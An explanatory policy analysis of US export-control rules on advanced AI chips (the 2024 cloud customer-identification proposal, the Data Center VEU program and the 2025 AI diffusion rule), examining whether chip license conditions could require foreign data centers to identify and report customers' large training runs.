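# Chip export license conditions as a way to make foreign data centers screen and report their customers

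## The gap in cloud customer checks, and how chip export licenses work

Export controls are government rules on which goods may leave a country, where they may go and who may use them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. Since October 2022, its controls have covered the advanced chips that companies use to train large AI models. When BIS licenses a shipment, it can attach conditions, which might require a foreign data center to identify its customers and report some of their activities to the US government.

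Suppose a developer incorporated in the United States, with American owners, wants to train a large model. Instead of using an American cloud company, it rents 30,000 H100-class chips (about as powerful as the H100, a data center processor from the American company NVIDIA) from an operator abroad. The operator is a foreign company with foreign owners, and it bought the chips outright.

American law reaches the developer, so Congress could require the developer to report the run. Requiring a report from the operator as well would provide a second source, so a developer that did not report a run or understated its size would risk being contradicted.

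### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the remote rental of computing power. The customer uses the provider's processors, storage and networks to run its own software. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making IaaS providers check who their customers are. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024; 89 FR 5698), carries out parts of two presidential orders.

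The older order explains most of the gap. President Trump (2021) aimed it at foreign hackers who rent American servers for an attack, then abandon them and rent others before investigators catch up. That purpose gave the order little reason to cover American customers or servers owned by foreign companies. President Biden's order of October 2023 added AI to the same framework, so that providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

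The proposal would have applied to "US IaaS providers", meaning any US person offering such a service. A US person is a citizen, a permanent resident, anyone located in the United States, or an entity organized under US law, including its foreign branches. BIS agreed to exclude foreign subsidiaries of American providers, as companies had asked when it first sought comments in 2021.

The proposal would have reached some foreign companies indirectly, by requiring American providers to make their foreign resellers run the same customer checks. It defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person that opens an account with a provider in order to resell the service. A provider that knew a reseller had not corrected its failings would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

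Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, verify the customer's identity, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. For a company, it would also have had to identify the beneficial owners, the individuals who exercise substantial control over it or hold at least 25 percent. The rule would have exempted an account if the customer and all beneficial owners were US persons. The provider would have had to establish this with reasonable diligence, so Americans would also have had to show who they were.

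The duty to report training runs had its own trigger, a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. A provider had 15 days to file after such a transaction, or after learning of one. How large is large? BIS left that to later interpretive rules, so the proposal never fixed a size. The contents of the report were more definite:

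- the foreign person's identity, contact details and means of payment
- the estimated number of operations in the run, with its expected start and completion dates
- the model of chip
- how the customer stored and protected the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model)
- any security incident in the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code or done other serious damage.

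Neither party to the 30,000-chip rental fits these definitions. The operator is not a US person, and it is not a reseller because it owns its chips and holds no account with an American provider. It would be outside the rule even if the developer were French. The developer is a US person with American owners, so even an American provider could have served it without filing anything. Apart from resellers, the proposal covered only American providers serving customers that were foreign or had a foreign beneficial owner.

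One of BIS's worked examples comes fairly close. In it, an American company trains a model for a foreign company, on machines housed in a third company's building, and the American company must report the run. But the run is reportable because the client is foreign, so an American company training a model for itself would not have had to file a report.

As of late 2026, BIS appears neither to have finalized the proposed rule nor to have withdrawn it. Comments closed on April 29, 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still gave the rule's status as "processing consultation" in April 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed and not enacted, though that entry relies on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had called for the rule's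 reporting requirements. The identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order and would probably be easier to revive, but reviving them as drafted would do nothing about the 30,000 chips.

### Permission to ship chips

The foreign operator depends on the United States for its chips. BIS controls these under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are authorized by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR apply to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They apply more clearly to shipping chips than to renting out chips that stay where they are. BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and lawyers now dispute whether it can be.

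Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, and a chip can go from there to a data center in the Gulf without passing through the United States. BIS regulates such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made goods under the EAR when they are the direct product of American technology, software or factory equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can apply even to a product with no American parts.

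Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. Under the rules of October 2023, which Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) summarizes, a seller needed a license to send advanced AI chips to several dozen countries, including China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The presumption was that BIS would deny applications for China and approve those for Saudi Arabia, unless the buyer there belonged to a group from China or another embargoed country. Germany and Malaysia were not on the list, so an ordinary buyer there could receive the same chips without a license. BIS has changed these country rules twice since then, but their logic is the same. If the suppliers of the operator in the example don't need a license, BIS has no license to attach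 a condition to.

A license applicant tells BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose, and BIS approves the application, refuses it, or approves it with conditions. A license condition is a duty that the exporter or the recipient must meet for the license to remain valid. BIS might approve the 30,000 chips on condition that the operator keeps them at a named site. It might also require the operator to report any customer that uses them for a training run above a stated size, though this use of conditions is untested. The operator has no general duty to obey the United States, but it would have accepted the chips on those terms and would presumably want more of them later.

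A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations. An exporter that meets its terms can ship without applying for a license and without BIS reviewing the deal first. BIS can write duties into an exception, but they are the same for everyone who uses it, whereas a license condition can be tailored to one operator and one site. Two exceptions written for AI chips, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance, ended with the November 2026 rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

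BIS grants validated end-user approval to the recipient. It vets the company once, and suppliers can then ship to that company without a license for each consignment. This was attractive for data centers because the company that knows the customers dealt directly with BIS, rather than learning its duties from a chip seller. The November 2026 rule also abolished the data center version, known as Data Center VEU.

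An end-use control requires a seller to get a license because of how an item will be used, regardless of its destination. A seller that could otherwise ship chips to Germany without a license may need one if it knows that the German buyer plans a restricted use. The data center control of November 2026, which concerns computing power for companies from embargoed countries, is an end-use control.

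Much then depends on what the seller knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of facts or willful avoidance of them. Sellers must also resolve red flags before shipping. A red flag is a sign of a possible violation, such as a buyer who will not explain what the chips are for. Together, these provisions make it risky for a seller to stay ignorant on purpose.

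BIS also uses lists, including Country Group D:5 and the Entity List. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 members at the end of 2026. Macau is not a member, and the chip rules name it separately. The membership changes over time. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes Nicaragua, which was not in the group in 2023. The Entity List names organizations to which exporters may not send specified goods without a license. BIS added 140 names, most of them Chinese, in a single rule in December 2024, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. An American developer with American owners has no connection with Country Group D:5 and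 would not ordinarily be on the Entity List, so an operator could screen every customer against both lists and have no reason to mention such a developer.

### How BIS measures a chip

Export rules need a number for how powerful a chip is, and the EAR use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, hence the 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length keeps a manufacturer from looking better or worse just by quoting its speed at a different bit length.

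An H100 performs at most about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers. That gives 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832, the figure that National Law Review (2026) uses for the chip. The H100 runs at half the speed on 16-bit numbers, but those numbers are twice as long, so the result is the same.

The capacity of a group of chips is the sum of their TPP. The operator's 30,000 chips total about 475 million, nearly forty times the 12 million at which the data center control of November 2026 starts to apply.

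TPP measures the hardware, not the size of a training run, which is the total number of operations the chips perform from start to finish. That total also depends on how long the chips run and how well the developer uses them. If the 30,000 chips train on 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of their peak speed, they perform roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day and reach 10<sup>26</sup> in about fourteen weeks. BIS would know the TPP from the license application, but it would need someone at the data center, or the developer, to report how long the chips ran and how well they were used.

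### Identifying, refusing and reporting

People use "know your customer" for at least three duties an operator may have: identifying a customer, refusing a customer, and reporting a customer's activity to the government. The 2024 proposal contained all three, and they worked quite differently.

The customer identification program required providers to collect and keep customers' names, owners and payment details, but not to routinely send the government a list of customers. The Commerce Department could demand a copy of a provider's written program within ten days. Investigators could seek the records of a particular account, but they first had to know which account to ask about.

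Under what the proposal called special measures, the Commerce Secretary could bar providers from opening or maintaining accounts, or impose conditions on them, for a foreign person with a pattern of using American services for cyberattacks or for people in a country where many did so. A provider can obey such an order without telling the government about its other customers or the ones it turned away.

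Only the reporting duty required companies to send out information without being asked. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argued that the record-keeping duty would have providers hold too much personal data for too long. It objected to the training reports on separate grounds, arguing that they would violate the Stored Communications Act, which prohibits providers from disclosing certain customer details to the government without a subpoena or other legal process. CDT wanted the department to limit the record-keeping and to either drop the compulsory reports, confine them to companies outside the Act, or make them comply with it.

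For the 30,000 chips, the duty to report is the most useful of the three. The US government would need a report giving the developer's name, the size of the run and its dates, and the duties to identify and refuse customers would not require an operator to send one. A duty to identify adds something mainly where the developer rents through an intermediary or conceals its owners, because an operator that signs a contract of that size already knows its customer's name. A duty to refuse does not help, because the purpose is to learn about the run, not to stop it.

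## The 2024 data center program: customer lists in return for chips

Eight months after proposing that American cloud companies check their customers, BIS started the Data Center VEU program, which required considerably more of foreign data centers. Suppliers could ship to a data center with VEU status without getting a license for each shipment. To get and keep that status, the data center had to give BIS a list of its customers and, twice a year, a description of how they were using its computing power.

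The rule appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on October 2 and took effect that day. ECRA exempts BIS rules from the requirement to invite comments first, so companies had no formal chance to object to the customer provisions beforehand. Most of the procedures came from an older program that BIS created in 2007, which by 2024 served trusted companies in China and India. BIS renamed that program General VEU and added the data center version, with extra duties.

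### Applying

If the operator of the 30,000 chips had its data center in the United Arab Emirates, it could have applied. The program covered every destination where the EAR required a license for advanced AI chips, except those in Country Group D:5. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024) gives ten examples, including Egypt, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the Emirates. Germany and Malaysia did not qualify. An ordinary operator there needed no license, so it had nothing to gain by handing over a customer list.

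Either the operator or a chip seller could submit the application. In both cases the operator had to provide a signed statement, from someone with authority to bind the company, that it would follow the program's rules and let US officials inspect. The application also had to describe:

- the operator's ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any dealings with governments, armed forces or organizations on the Entity List
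- the chips it wanted, why it needed them and where it would use them
- its physical security, its cybersecurity and its rules on employee access
- how much computing power its various end uses required
- how it managed its customers' identities and access, if it was a cloud provider
- how it would keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of its supply chain.

The operator also had to supply "a list of current and potential customers of the data center". The list had to include customers of every size and nationality, American as well as Chinese. BIS did not define "potential", but a developer negotiating to rent the whole site would presumably count.

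An operator could leave out the customer list only if it faced "a legal prohibition or other such exceptional circumstances". A secrecy or data protection law in the host country might have been enough. A confidentiality clause in the operator's own contract seems a weaker excuse, because such clauses are common and, if they counted, many operators could have avoided the duty just by signing one.

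BIS did not specify what the list had to contain, and the rule, unlike the cloud proposal, did not prescribe customer details or identity checks. If the developer rented through an intermediary, an operator could arguably have listed only the intermediary, unless BIS used its authority to ask for more during its review.

BIS also treated the information in an application as a continuing representation, so the operator had to report any material change promptly, both while BIS was considering the request and after approval. Renting all 30,000 chips to a customer who was not on the original list would seem to be a material change, though BIS did not say whether new customers counted.

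### Review and approval

The application went to the End-User Review Committee, which is chaired by the Commerce Department and includes the State, Defense and Energy Departments. The committee considered the operator's record on export controls, its relationships with American and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent misuse or diversion of its computing power. It could also require a visit by officials before approval.

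Approval also depended partly on the host government. In the explanation published with the rule in the Federal Register, BIS said the committee would consider whether that government had given assurances about safe and secure use of the technology, and that an interested company's government "will need to engage the Commerce and State Departments". The press release, BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), says only that the program "may include" such assurances. The regulation itself lists the country's own export controls as a factor but not the assurances, so their exact legal status is unclear. Still, an applicant whose government refused to talk to US officials would probably have had a poor chance of approval.

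If the committee agreed, BIS would send a letter granting the status. The letter would name the items the operator could receive and set conditions tailored to that data center's national security and foreign policy risks. BIS would also add the operator's name and addresses to a public list in the EAR, and suppliers could start shipping.

BIS gave five examples of conditions. Two of them concerned site security and inspections, and the rest concerned who could use the computers. An operator might have to:

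- bar individuals working for entities or countries "of concern"
- bar any national working for, or on behalf of, a party on the Entity List
- keep the computing power it provided to entities or countries of concern below certain thresholds.

BIS left "of concern" undefined and gave no figures for the thresholds. The examples appear only in the explanation, so an operator would have had to follow whatever conditions its own letter contained. None of the examples would have affected an American developer with American owners. But they showed that BIS was willing to use an approval to control remote access, at a time when its general rules mostly dealt with where the chips went.

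The operator also had to keep the chips at its own approved sites and could not reexport them without separate permission. It could evidently rent them out remotely, since BIS asked cloud providers how they managed their tenants. But nobody, including the operator's customers, could use the chips for activities covered by the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the EAR. An operator would therefore have needed at least a rough idea of what its customers were doing.

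### Reports, inspections and revocation

Once it was receiving chips under the program, the operator had to report to BIS twice a year, by July 15 for January through June and by the following January 15 for July through December. Each report had to include, "as appropriate", an inventory of the chips received, the dates they arrived and who received them, an account of how the computing power was being used, and "a list of current customers with a description of their utilization".

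The reporting provision did not repeat the exception for legal prohibitions. An operator subject to a secrecy law would have had to rely on the words "as appropriate", and the regulation does not specify who decides what is appropriate. BIS described the authorizations as specifying what each report must include, which suggests that the approval letter would have settled the question.

BIS planned to review operators' records periodically, including the information in their semiannual reports and the customer lists those reports contained. Operators had to show officials the records on request, on site if necessary.

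The program's main sanction was loss of status. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke all or part of an approval, and the paragraph giving it that power does not list any grounds it had to show. BIS has removed companies from the older General VEU program, which listed ten companies in China when the data center rule came out. Three of them were off the list by February 2025, and in September 2025 BIS removed three more, covering the Chinese operations of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix.

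Revocation would have hurt an operator that wanted more chips, but it would not have recovered chips already delivered, so an operator with no plans to expand would have had less reason to fear it.

Some duties could also end without any decision about the operator. Under the Federal Register text, conditions attached to particular items ended if those items stopped needing a license for the data center's location, or if a license exception became available. If the United States had relaxed its export controls on the Emirates, the operator could have stopped following those conditions, although BIS could still have pursued earlier violations and reviewed the old records.

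### What BIS would have learned about the developer

The American developer would have been on the customer list, which makes the program more useful for the opening case than the 2024 cloud proposal. The facts that put the operator beyond that proposal would not have exempted it from this reporting duty. BIS would have learned the developer's name from the application if the two were already negotiating, and otherwise from a notice of material change or the next semiannual report.

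How much a report disclosed about the training run would have depended largely on the operator, because the rule required a description of the customer's "utilization" and did not elaborate. An operator might have reported that the developer used 30,000 chips from January to June to train AI models. It might instead have written only that the developer rented computing power for AI development, which would not clearly have violated any provision.

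Even with the fuller answer, BIS could only have estimated how much computing the developer could have done. If all 30,000 chips ran for the 181 days from January through June, they would perform about 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at full speed on 16-bit numbers, or about 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. BIS could not have told whether those operations produced one very large model or twenty smaller ones, or whether the developer spent some of the period running a finished model for its own users instead of training.

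No provision required customers to report the number of operations in a run, the purpose of the model or the developer's safety measures. The rule required a great deal of information about the data center's security, but none about how the customer protected its model weights or whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The reports would also have come too late for some runs. A fourteen-week run that started in January would have ended about three months before the July deadline.

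The cloud proposal would have required reporting several of the missing details, but it would not have covered this run. Data Center VEU covered a foreign operator with an American customer but required a much less specific report.

BIS could probably have asked for the extra detail without amending the regulation, because it had said the reports would contain "information such as" the four items and that conditions would be tailored to each data center. A letter to the Emirati operator could have required it to report the size and dates of any training run above a stated number of operations. But every condition about customers in BIS's published examples concerned people, entities or countries it distrusted, which suggests that it was not thinking about training runs.

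### Why an operator might agree

Data Center VEU could ask about all customers, not just foreign ones, mainly because operators had to volunteer.

A general rule applies even to companies that have asked the government for nothing. It has to cover small and large providers, so it must define each duty in a way that works for all of them. A company that objects to a duty can only comply, challenge it or leave the business.

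BIS said Data Center VEU would give operators easier and more predictable access to chips "in return for their commitment" to US security requirements. An operator that found those requirements too demanding could apply for ordinary licenses instead. Under the rule, being turned down for the program created no new license requirement and did not make a company ineligible for licenses. Avoiding a separate license for each purchase could be a large benefit to a data center that expected to buy chips in many batches over several years. King & Spalding called this a significant commercial advantage but warned that the application process set significant hurdles.

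Making the program voluntary also helped it reach foreign companies. The United States has no general power to make an Emirati company hand over its customer list, but it can withhold approval until the company signs a promise to do so. Involving the host government at the start made it less likely that local law would interfere later. With only a few operators, officials could write separate terms for each and read the reports themselves.

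The program was voluntary only in a limited sense. An Emirati operator that wanted American chips needed BIS's permission, either through the program or through an ordinary license, and BIS could attach conditions to both. The operator's customers had even less choice, because the operator agreed to disclose their business and the rule did not require their consent. An operator's agreement also does not settle whether Congress gave BIS the power to ask about American customers.

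The exchange also applied only where chip exports required a license, so an American developer that wanted to keep its name off BIS's lists could have rented chips in Germany.

### Uptake and removal

BIS expected the rule to produce ten applications, according to its paperwork estimate in the Federal Register, which did not say what period the number covered. BIS processed the applications under an existing approval for license forms, which estimated 29.4 minutes per submission. That estimate almost certainly did not reflect the work of assembling a customer list, a cybersecurity plan and a supply chain plan. Still, ten applications would not have been a failure if they came from the companies building the largest sites in the Gulf.

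There is no public evidence that BIS approved any data centers under the program. As of February 4, 2025, BIS's list contained seven companies in China and one in India, all under General VEU. A data center had to appear on that list before it could receive chips under the program, so BIS had evidently approved none by then.

A later approval is possible but seems unlikely. The program had run for just over three months when the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 split it into two new kinds of approval, UVEU and NVEU. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and planned to rescind it. After that, an operator would have had little reason to spend months applying for a status the government intended to abolish.

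No operator is known to have filed a customer report. It is therefore unclear how much detail operators would have put into a "description of their utilization", whether BIS would have accepted a vague one, or whether customers would have switched to other providers.

The customer-list requirement stayed in the regulations for some time after the program's prospects had faded. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, still showed it in June 2026, though by then only for NVEU applicants. Katten reports that the November 2026 rule formally rescinded the data center program along with the rest of the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule removed "most of" the diffusion rule and gives the effective date as November 19, 2026. If Katten's account is right, the program was in the regulations for just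 over two years.

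## The January 2025 AI diffusion rule: limits on who may use the chips

The 2024 program did not apply in countries like Germany, where ordinary operators could buy chips without a license. In January 2025 BIS introduced a license requirement for every country, but exempted most companies in Germany and 17 other allied countries, provided they did not rent computing power to companies from elsewhere for training the largest models.

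The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, took effect on January 13, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but BIS dropped the rule that month, so most of its duties never applied. They still show in some detail what BIS thought it could ask of a foreign data center in return for chips.

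### A license requirement for every country

The requirement covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, a threshold the H100 far exceeded, and some less powerful chips with high performance for their size. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule, so covered chips made in Taiwan needed a license wherever they were going. Every foreign operator's supplier would need either a license or an exemption, and BIS could attach duties to both.

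BIS divided the world into three groups:

- The allied countries were the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said their governments had measures to stop diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.
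- The embargoed countries were those in Country Group D:5, plus Macau. BIS kept its presumption that it would deny applications for them.
- All other countries were subject to caps on how much computing power they could import. These capped countries included the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia, Poland and Switzerland.

The rule's limits depended on where a company and its ultimate parent were headquartered, as well as where the data center was located. A Chinese-owned data center in Germany would have faced the same presumption of denial as one in China.

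### Routes to the chips

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) let a company buy as many chips as it liked if the company, its headquarters and its ultimate parent were all located in allied countries. The owner of the chips had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to rent them out to train the most advanced models for any company from outside the allied countries, unless BIS agreed. Once an owner's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send the certificate to BIS.

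License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) covered small orders. It let a buyer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s. The buyer certified that it was within the limit, and the seller gave BIS a copy of the certificate. The certificate did not require information about the buyer's cloud customers.

Larger orders from capped countries could go through the ordinary license process. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for a country reached a total of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, from 2025 through 2027. After that it would refuse. It could raise a country's cap by up to 100 percent if that country's government gave assurances about protecting the chips. Each application had to include a purchase order for the actual quantity.

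BIS also split the data center program in two. Universal Validated End User (UVEU) status was for companies from allied countries, and one approval let a company build data centers anywhere except in embargoed countries. In return, the company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and other allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. A UVEU headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power there. These percentages applied only to chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, so an American company could have rented 30,000 chips abroad without using up any of its foreign share.

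National Validated End User (NVEU) status was open to companies from any country that was not embargoed, but each approval covered only one country. In early 2025, an NVEU could install up to 633 million TPP in that country, or about 40,000 H100s. The limit was set to rise to about 100,000 H100s by the end of that year and 320,000 in 2027. BIS said these limits were about twelve months behind the cluster sizes it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

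NVEU status could have been very valuable to a company in a capped country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips for UVEUs and NVEUs did not count against the country's cap. By 2027 a single NVEU in the Emirates could have held more than six times what all operators there without VEU status combined could have received under license. But the company's government would probably have had to cooperate. The data center guidelines made an arrangement with the United States a condition of eligibility, although another part of the rule said only that officials "may" seek assurances.

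### Conditions on the data center

Both kinds of data center had to follow guidelines that BIS set out in 19 numbered paragraphs, on subjects ranging from the owner's investors to the disposal of old chips. Under the 2024 program, BIS had mostly asked applicants to describe their own arrangements, but the new guidelines prescribed many of them.

The ownership conditions barred a company from having ties to military or intelligence end users, as the EAR define them, or being under control or influence from embargoed countries. The company had to report most investments from those countries and follow American outbound investment rules, which restrict Americans from putting money into certain Chinese technology companies. This duty applied "regardless of whether such VEU, entity, or individual is a U.S. person", so an Emirati operator, for example, would have had to obey those rules. This is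 a useful precedent for a reporting condition because BIS used access to chips to impose a duty that otherwise applied only to US persons.

For physical and cyber security, a data center had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services handling unclassified federal data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response. Companies had until January 15, 2026, to meet these standards and the ones for AI security and staff.

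Operators had to plan how they would vet everyone with access to the site "or corresponding systems". Taken literally, that could include a tenant's engineers logging in from another country, though the more detailed checks applied to people who could enter the data center unescorted. Operators had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country, and do extra vetting of former employees of companies from those countries. They also had to run a separate program to detect insider threats.

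Under the supply chain conditions, a data center had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in embargoed countries. It also had to arrange secure transport for its chips, report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days, and make sure discarded chips could not be put to prohibited uses.

The conditions on customers were less specific. An operator had to carry out "end user due diligence" and make sure its chips did not support military or intelligence bodies from embargoed countries, or activities such as unlawful surveillance and censorship. BIS did not specify which documents to collect from customers or how to trace their owners. It also did not generally bar remote access. Operators could let customers run finished models on rented chips, and BIS said it would prohibit this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United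 States.

A UVEU or NVEU needed BIS's permission to train a model covered by the new control on model weights (generally one trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations) in a data center outside the allied countries. It also needed permission to provide computing power for training such a model, wherever the data center was, if the customer was headquartered outside those countries. It could fine-tune an existing model without permission if this added no more than 25 percent to the original training operations.

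A company that stored the finished weights of such a model had to keep them on machines that no other organization used. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy them.

Operators had to report the chips at each site to BIS every February 1 and August 1. They also had to file the January and July reports inherited from the 2024 program, in which NVEUs had to list their customers. Operators had to keep "logs and other records of usage" for five years and let BIS audit them. BIS could probably have used the logs to estimate the size of a training run, but it would first have needed a reason to ask for them.

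These duties fell mainly on the owner of the chips, which had to apply for the approval. If another company operated the chips, that company needed its own UVEU or NVEU approval and so had to accept the same guidelines. A landlord or security contractor might have had to sign assurances about its part of the work, but tenants did not sign any such assurances. An operator might have passed some of the duties on to tenants through its rental contracts, but the tenants would have owed them to the operator, not to BIS.

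### What changed from the 2024 program

The 2024 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* required descriptions of use for the data center as a whole and for each customer. The diffusion rule removed both requirements.

| Subject | 2024 program | UVEU | NVEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible locations | Countries where AI chips needed a license, except Country Group D:5 | Any country except embargoed ones | One country per approval, except embargoed ones |
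| Limit on quantity | None in the rule | Percentages of the company's total computing power | About 40,000 H100s per country, rising to 320,000 |
| Security | Applicant described its own measures | FedRAMP High and other fixed standards | Same as UVEU |
| Customer list with the application | Yes, unless the law prohibited it or in other exceptional circumstances | No | Yes, with the same exception |
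| Customer list twice a year | Yes | No | Yes |
| Description of each customer's use | Yes | No | No |
| Training the largest models | No specific limit | BIS permission needed outside allied countries or for companies based outside them | Same as UVEU |
| Extra conditions for one operator | Yes, set in its approval letter | None at the original application | Possible, depending on the country |

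Under the new rule, BIS would have learned much more about the data center but less about what customers were doing in it. In its explanation of the rule, BIS does not say why it dropped the descriptions of use. It may have thought the training limit was a better way to catch the training runs it cared about most, since an operator that needed permission for a run would have to describe it.

The last row of the table matters for any attempt to add a reporting duty. BIS had promised that when it first approved a UVEU, it would not impose requirements beyond the published guidelines, though it could still add conditions when the company expanded into a new country. But with an NVEU, BIS could set requirements from the start to match the risks of the location.

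### The control on model weights

BIS gives each controlled item a classification number, and it created 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. BIS chose that threshold because models trained with fewer operations were already on computers around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little.

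The control did not apply to models whose weights had been published, or to unpublished models that took less computing power to train than would be needed to match the best published one. This computing threshold would have risen as published models improved. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

The rule required a license to send controlled model weights to any other country. BIS would presume denial for end users headquartered outside the allied countries. BIS worried that weights are easy to copy and that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model.

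The control also covered models trained abroad. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule by treating a data center like a factory, with the chips as major components of the plant and the weights as its product. Any weights above the threshold were subject to the EAR if the chips used to train them were. A French developer that trained such a model in Germany on NVIDIA chips would have needed a license, or an exception, to send it to Brazil.

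This gave BIS authority over the tenant regardless of the tenant's contract with the operator. But the license requirement applied when someone transferred the weights, not when training began. A developer that left its model on a server in Germany would not have needed a license just for completing the training run.

The control would have changed fairly little for a developer based in the United States. License Exception AIA let companies from allied countries receive controlled weights at their own facilities anywhere outside the embargoed countries, if the storage met the security and staffing standards described above. The developer had to keep records but did not have to notify BIS, so the control gave BIS no routine way to learn that an American company had trained a large model abroad.

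BIS also added a red flag for cloud companies that help train such models. They were supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights, and then apply for a license or tell the customer that it might need one. But the red flag applied only if the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the allied countries, so cloud companies would not have had to ask an American developer with American owners.

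### The 30,000 chips in Germany and the Emirates

Suppose first that the operator is a German company with a data center in Germany. It could have bought all 30,000 chips under License Exception AIA. Since the developer was from an allied country, the operator could have rented it the whole site for a run of any size. BIS would have known about the chips because a purchase of about 475 million TPP was large enough that it received the operator's certificate, but the certificate did not name customers, so BIS would not have known about the developer.

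To keep its promise about training, the operator would still have had to check where its largest customers were based. BIS used the certificate to attach a duty about cloud customers to an exception for allied countries, and could presumably have used it to require a report of any run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including runs by Americans.

An Emirati operator would have had a harder time getting 30,000 chips. Buying them through the small-order exception would have taken almost 18 years. Buying them under ordinary licenses would have used 60 percent of the Emirates' allocation for 2025 to 2027. BIS could have attached conditions to those licenses, but the rule did not require ordinary licensees to provide a customer list. If the operator had been an NVEU, its limit would have covered all 30,000 chips from the first quarter of 2025.

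BIS would then have received the developer's name, either with the application or in a later report. The report would not have had to mention the training run. If the run stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, BIS might have learned nothing else.

A larger training run would probably have needed BIS's permission, even though the developer was American, because the data center was outside the allied countries. This limit seems more likely to have covered customers' models as well as the operator's own, because the same sentence treats renting out computing power as a form of training, and BIS wanted the clusters for the most advanced models to be in lower-risk countries. The wording is not entirely clear, though, and an operator could have argued that the limit covered only models it trained for itself.

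The rule did not specify what a request for permission had to contain, but BIS could hardly have decided on one without knowing who the developer was and roughly how large the training run would be. It would therefore have had this information before these runs began. Even with permission to train, the operator might not have been able to keep the finished weights in the Emirates, because a separate guideline prohibited storing them there unless a company from an allied country owned or operated the facility.

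If a French company owned the Emirati data center, it could have applied for UVEU status and avoided listing its customers. To keep 30,000 chips within the 7 percent limit, it would have needed the equivalent of roughly 430,000 H100s worldwide, so only a very large company could have done this. The limit on training would still have applied. An American developer could have avoided these restrictions by moving its training run to Germany.

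### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS argued that country-by-country controls were too easy to evade. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where they needed no license. A worldwide license requirement, it said, would let it examine risky deals and see where the chips were going, who was using them and for what. The caps were meant to keep the largest training clusters in places where theft and diversion were less likely, while leaving other countries enough computing power for everything except the most advanced models.

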